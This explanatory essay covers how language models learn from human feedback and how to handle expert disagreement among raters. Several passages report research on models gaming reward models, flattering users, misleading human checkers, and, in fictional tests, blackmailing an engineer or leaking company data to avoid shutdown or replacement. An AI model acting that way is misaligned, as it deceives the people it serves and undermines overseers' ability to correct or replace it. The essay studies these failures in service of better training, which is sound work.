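People learn some judgments quickly only because of what they already know, as the novices did with the chick sexers' instruction sheet. A lesson that succeeds with people may therefore fail with a model that lacks that background, or work even better with one that has picked it up from reading. We can't use the speed at which people learn to predict which will happen.

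Shared aims matter most where the feedback is wrong or incomplete. A nurse praised for neat records knows that the praise is no reason to neglect a sick baby.

### Learning to please the teacher

A model trained to earn a high score will also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a confident but worthless bluff. The reward model gives it 10 points and correctly scores every other answer at 8 or less. If we generate ten answers and keep the one with the highest score, we will get a bluff about 1% of the time. If we generate 5,000, we will get one more than 99% of the time. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but choosing from more answers turns its rare mistake into the usual result.

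Researchers saw this early. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries in 2020, people at first liked the summaries more as training went on. As the model trained harder on predicted approval, they began to like them less, though the predicted approval kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large model in place of human raters so that they could measure the decline. When they picked the best of many answers, the true score followed

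true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls.

Flattery is a common way to win approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, so more ratings from people like them would not have solved the problem.

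In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI released the update after it did well in tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The testers had no figures to support this, but their tacit judgment proved more accurate than the measurements.

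Models can also learn to make their mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people check a model's answers under a time limit. Training on human approval made the model no better at the tasks. But people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming.

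### Do human pupils do this too?

Pupils also learn what pleases their examiners. Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied an American school district that switched to a different mathematics test. Average third-grade scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. When the researchers then gave some pupils the old test, scores on it had dropped by about half a school year. Much of the pupils' gain was skill at one particular test.

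Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made of fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Training on many similar scenarios reduced misconduct in the test but not in separate checks with different kinds of situations, so the test became less useful for detecting the problem.

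People and models therefore both learn to satisfy the examiner, though probably to different degrees. A pupil gets a few attempts at each kind of question, may be embarrassed to flatter, and often wants to be good at the subject. A medical student also expects to treat patients after the exam. A model in training may make thousands of attempts, and training makes whatever raises the score more likely, even if a person would be embarrassed to do it. Teachers who rely on pupils' restraint without noticing may be surprised by how a model responds to the same marks.

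### Knowing what is right and doing it

A learner may also give the right judgment when asked and then act against it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found that during tests an Anthropic model often took an action that it called harmful when asked directly.

People also fail to do things they know they should. Doctors and nurses know that they should clean their hands between patients, but a 2010 review by Erasmus and colleagues found a median compliance rate of 40% across hospital studies. So even in people, an exam that only requires stating the right decision can't fully test judgment. Asch's study of obstetricians was more informative because it measured what happened to their patients.

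The same applies to feedback on models. If people rate only what a model writes about hard choices, they may teach it to describe good conduct without changing what it does as an agent. *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that models often break their own stated principles when they answer users, and proposes training to make the two match. One version changes the model's behaviour to fit its stated principles, and the other changes its explanations to fit its behaviour. The second version makes the explanations more useful for predicting what the model will do, but doesn't improve its behaviour.

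### Teaching with comments and reasons

Models can learn from written feedback, not only from scores. Scheurer and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had people comment on a model's summaries. The model used each comment to rewrite the summary several times, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites that best reflected the comments. With only 100 comments, they brought a version of GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarizing.

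Companies now want models to learn general principles this way. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company is exploring training that teaches models why the principles matter. Its models do not yet fully meet the new spec, according to Phoenix Tech (2026), a Chinese news service that cites Reuters.

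Learning good judgment also requires examples of difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in the spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Similarly, a pathologist who had studied only harmless moles and advanced melanomas wouldn't have learned how to diagnose the cases in between.

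Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that giving a model reasons can change what it learns from examples. They trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining why it should prefer certain cheeses. The first copy's documents described the cheeses as affordable, and the second's linked them to American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The documents had supplied what the examples had in common, which Polanyi's pupils had to guess from their teacher's examples.

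Li and colleagues then tried this in a more serious scenario. They put models in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them access to information that the company might replace them. The models could prevent their replacement by harmful actions such as leaking company data. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
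| Examples of good answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples worked nearly as well alone as together. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But when Qwen3 trained on up to 80,000 examples with written-out reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, so in that case enough examples could replace the explanation.

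To test whether a longer list of rules would work as well as explaining them, the researchers wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the reasons for them, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the explained version. The reasons and the subrules both reduced misconduct, but the gap between them was larger in how often a model misused its own rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, this rate fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons.

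Kutasov and colleagues also found that reasons helped. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well reduced misconduct in their test only from 22% to 15%. Using Anthropic's reward model to choose the examples worked even less well, probably because it had not learned what good behaviour looks like in such situations. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%. These answers may have been better in other ways too, so the reasons may not explain the whole drop. The cheese experiment isolates the effect of reasons better because its examples were identical.

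Their most efficient lessons showed an assistant advising a user who faced a dilemma, and explaining the advice. A model trained on about 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of this advice did as well in the test as one trained on 85 million tokens in which the assistant faced the dilemmas itself. It also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. A model can say one thing and do another, but learning to explain good decisions improved this model's own decisions.

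These results seem to conflict with Lin and colleagues' study, in which experts' own criteria made a model worse at predicting their scores. The source of the reasons may explain the difference. In the Anthropic experiments, AI models wrote the examples to fit existing principles, so the reasons matched the examples. Experts who explain a tacit judgment may give reasons they did not use. Before training a model on such reasons, developers could test whether they help someone who doesn't know the expert's verdicts predict them on new cases.

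## What can be done when trained experts still disagree?

An organisation whose experts disagree can hire more of them, give them more information, get them to talk, or put someone in charge of deciding. Each remedy suits one kind of disagreement and does little for the others. Hiring more experts, for example, will average out slips but won't settle a dispute between opposing views. It therefore helps to find out why the experts disagree before choosing a remedy.

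### Finding the cause

There are five checks, which run roughly from cheap to expensive. Suppose two doctors, Ames and Burke, read 1,000 answers that a medical chatbot wrote, and approve or reject each one. They disagree on 300. (All the numbers about Ames and Burke are invented.)

Start by showing the doctors some of the answers again a few weeks later, without telling them. Each doctor reverses 10% of their earlier verdicts. If slips are independent and equally common on every answer, two doctors with identical opinions would also disagree 10% of the time. If their settled opinions differ on a share d of the answers, the share on which they disagree will be

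0.10 + (1 − 2 × 0.10) × d

They disagreed on 0.30 of the answers, so d is 0.25. Without slips, they would disagree on 250 answers.

Some real raters are far less consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a person who had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. Dropping such people can change the result. In another dataset, people who rated similar requests more consistently also rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100, and leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would produce a better model. They also point out that repeated ratings cannot reveal when raters interpret a question differently, since one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative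 and another may consistently take it to mean comforting.

People can still disagree a lot after their slips are removed. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studied models that detect toxic online comments. These models scored 0.95 for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, which made the task seem nearly solved. The researchers used repeated questions to estimate how often people slip, then compared the models' verdicts with each person's settled opinion instead of the majority's. By this measure, even a model that always predicted the majority label would score only 0.73.

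The next check is for severity. Of the 250 answers the doctors disagree on, Burke rejects 210 and Ames rejects 40. Both doctors score each answer out of 100 and approve those with at least 60. Burke's scores are 12 points lower on average, and adding 12 points to each of them reduces the disagreements to 120.

With many raters who each see different cases, simple averages would confuse a harsh rater with one who happened to get bad answers. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain its formula, which for the chatbot's answers would be

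log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − height of step k

The "question" is the quality the rater scores, such as accuracy or kindness. A rater who is one unit more severe than another has 2.7 times lower odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores.

The model can also show that a scale isn't working. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate online comments for hate speech. The language models agreed closely on whether a comment called for violence (alpha 0.76), but the steps of their five-point scale came out in the wrong order, which agreement alone would not have revealed.

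Severity corrections usually assume that a rater is equally severe with every case, an assumption that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. Such corrections would have done little to reduce disagreement among the federal judges in the Second Circuit experiment, because most of them were harsh in some cases and lenient in others.

Ames and Burke are next given the information they lacked, such as each patient's age, medicines and earlier messages. They now disagree on 70 answers. A model trained on the new verdicts needs the same information. Without it, the training data will contain similar answers with different labels and nothing to explain the difference.

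More information does not always help. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of comments. They measured ambiguity, or how unsure each person was, separately from disagreement, or how much people differed. Adding context to the most ambiguous tenth of items reduced ambiguity by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. But adding context to every item raised disagreement by 2% to 4%, perhaps because people had more details to weigh differently.

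Suppose the doctors then discuss the 70 answers and settle 40, mostly because one doctor had overlooked something, such as a dangerous drug interaction. On the other 30, each understands the other's reasons, but neither changes their mind.

Discussion can reveal ordinary causes of disagreement. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists classify 1,920 half-minute stretches of sleep recordings. The technologists disagreed on 29% of them. They discussed 30 of these disagreements and settled every one, though they were free to declare a case irresolvable. One common cause was that they had set their screens to different scales, so the same brain waves looked larger to one technologist than to another. In three cases, the disagreement disappeared once they had settled an earlier stretch of the same recording.

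The agreed answers matched one technologist's original answers no better than chance (kappa 0.02). The discussion may have corrected that person's mistakes, or that person may have given way. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tried to make giving way less likely in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Online workers discussed cases in groups of three, then gave their final answers privately, with "irresolvable" as an option. Whether a group settled a case depended partly on why its members had disagreed. *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses a method that takes less work, asking people to review the labels and reasons they gave earlier. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still stands by their reason.

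### Teaching novices to take sides

The last 30 answers are all to patients with incurable illnesses who ask how long they have left. Ames approves answers that give a figure, while Burke wants the chatbot to first find out how much the patient wants to know. The two doctors seem to have different standards, but each could also be inventing reasons for verdicts that follow no pattern.

To find out, the hospital collects several hundred new answers of this kind and has both doctors judge them. It sets aside 100 on which they disagree. It then randomly assigns medical students to groups and teaches them with the remaining answers. Finally, the students judge the 100 answers.

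| Who taught the students | Sided with Ames | Sided with Burke |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 86% | 14% |
| Burke | 17% | 83% |
| Both, without saying whose verdict was whose | 52% | 48% |
| Nobody | 49% | 51% |

Each doctor's students learned to judge new cases as their teacher does, so each doctor has a standard that someone else can learn. The students who saw the mixed verdicts learned neither standard, and the doctors shared no standard they could have learned instead. These students were in the same position as a model trained on both doctors' labels without being told which doctor gave each one.

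*Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic disagreement, which a model can learn, from random disagreement, which it cannot. But students can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a standard, so the hospital should also ask the doctors whether they stand by the rule their students learned and, where possible, check that rule against patient outcomes. If Ames's students had done no better than untaught students, Ames might have had no standard, or might have taught it badly. This test is a proposal and the least tried of the five checks.

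| Check | Disagreements left | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 300 | |
| Repeat some cases | 250 | Collect more verdicts on each answer |
| Adjust for severity | 120 | Correct the scores |
| Add missing information | 70 | Give it to the raters and the model |
| Discuss | 30 | Use the agreed verdicts and write down the reasons |
| Teach novices | 30 | Choose a standard, or keep both |

### When experts slip

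The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much averaging more ratings helps, but a plain average counts careless raters as much as careful ones. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers:

1. Take the majority's answer to each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. For each rater, work out how often they give each possible answer when the truth seems to be yes, and when it seems to be no.
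3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, so that more accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method finds that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The accurate rater says yes to a case and the others say no. If yes and no are equally common, the odds in favour of yes are

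(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

So there is an 80% chance that the answer is yes, although most of the raters said no.

The method assumes that each case has one right answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. If six of ten doctors shared Ames's standard and four shared Burke's, it would score the four as unreliable and treat Ames's standard as the truth, with near certainty.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used this method to train language models on pairs of answers. They dropped pairs that the method classified as ties and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. For five equally reliable raters, their formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split a weight of 0.51, so the split pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

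This raised one small model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers to difficult requests with those of an older GPT-4 model. Estimating the raters' accuracy without the extra weighting raised the win rate to 45.4%, while the weighting alone lowered it to 42.5%, so most of the gain came from better labels. With a different small model and the same training method, the win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Huang and colleagues also assume a single underlying preference for each pair, though they describe it as a statistical summary, not the one correct answer.

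One option is to train only on cases where people agree. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tried this with a simulated figure that had to learn to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of movements. The researchers then trained the figure on 100 pairs, chosen in three ways. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

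| How the researchers chose the pairs | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement between people | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| At random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement between people | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the most agreement worked worse than training on randomly chosen pairs for standing and walking, and about as well for running. People may agree most about obvious comparisons, which teach the figure little. The experiment used simple movements and a single round of feedback, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to test filtering by agreement before relying on it.

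### When experts know different things

A cardiologist may judge advice about heart drugs very well and advice about depression poorly. A single accuracy figure for each rater doesn't show this difference. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out in *The Expertise Problem* that the reliability of feedback depends on both who gives it and which part of the task it concerns, whereas standard training methods treat all feedback as equally reliable.

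A developer could allow for this by changing the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer. One simple way is to multiply the difference by a number k that depends on how much the rater knows about the topic. If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, a rater with k = 1 will choose A 88% of the time, while a rater with k = 0.25 will choose it only 62% of the time. Training then treats the second rater's choices as weaker evidence. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a similar adjustment. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjustment produced reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy.

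This remedy assumes that the developer knows who is good at what. The developer can find out by testing raters on questions with known answers. Without such questions, the developer may have to judge raters by how often they agree with their colleagues, which would penalise a cardiologist who notices a mistake that the others miss.

### When experts want different answers

None of these methods can settle the dispute between Ames and Burke. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous choices don't contain enough information to find even the answer that suits people best on average.

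Suppose raters choose answer X over answer Y 53% of the time. They may all have the same slight preference for X, in which case X is better on average. Or 60% of them may rate X two points higher while 40% rate Y five points higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group would then choose X 88% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time, which also comes to 53% overall, but Y is better on average by 0.8 points. A developer can't distinguish these two cases from anonymous choices, however many there are, but can easily see the two groups by tracking which choices came from the same person.

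Ignoring such groups can produce an answer that hardly anyone wants. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. A common training method favours medium summaries, although long and short ones both score higher on average. Developers should therefore record a code with each label that identifies the rater. One of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used has no such codes, so they had to treat each position in the list of ratings as one person.

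With those codes, a model can learn to predict each expert separately. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, did this for toxic comments:

1. They trained a model to predict how each person in the dataset would rate a new comment.
2. Someone chooses the make-up of a jury of twelve, such as six women and six men.
3. The system repeatedly draws people who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict.

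The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so much of what the full model had learned was about individuals.

The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. Their juries were more diverse than the original raters and changed 14% of the verdicts. This shows how much can depend on who is asked, though not that the new verdicts were better. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A hospital could use this to see whether an answer would fail if one more palliative care doctor sat on the panel.

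Someone with the authority to do so must still choose the jury's members, and a predicted juror can't explain a vote or change it after hearing the others. Even so, predicting each expert's judgment separately can help when the aim is a single answer. Schaekermann and colleagues cite work on eye disease in which combining separate models of each doctor could beat one model trained on the majority's labels.

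The chatbot could also report the spread of opinion, for example by telling a patient that some doctors would give a figure now and others would talk first. This assumes that the patient can use the information, and that the panel represents the profession. Reporting the spread doesn't help when the system must choose one action, such as removing a comment from a website or leaving it up.

Another option is to let users choose within limits. The chatbot could ask patients whether they want a figure. This works if patients understand the choice and the consequences fall mainly on them. Otherwise an accountable body, such as a medical college or a regulator, can decide, much as the US Sentencing Commission did when it wrote the federal sentencing guidelines. The body needs the authority to do so, and it should publish its reasons and have a way to correct its mistakes.

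### One standard or several?

The case for a single standard is strongest in an emergency. Suppose a user has taken too many painkillers and asks whether to worry. The chatbot should tell them to get help immediately, regardless of which doctor labelled similar examples or which setting the user chose last month. With one standard, the developer can also test whether the chatbot follows it. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be preferable where a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

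But the need for a predictable answer doesn't determine which answer to choose. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters often disagree about whether a model should refuse a request on safety grounds. A strict standard could make a chatbot consistently refuse to help a nurse who asks about overdoses in order to treat one.

A standard can also produce agreement by leaving out what people care about. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how researchers worked hard to get people to agree on how violent television programmes were. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights.

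A single standard therefore makes most sense where a wrong answer could do serious, irreversible harm, or where the harm would fall on someone other than the user. The question that divides Ames and Burke is different because patients vary in how much they want to know. A chatbot can give everyone the same instructions about an overdose and let each patient decide whether to hear a prognosis.

Even when an accountable body imposes one standard, the developer should keep the labels of the experts who disagreed. Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists could not show whose approach helps patients most, but a later study of patients might. A developer that has kept only the average will then have to collect the ratings again.
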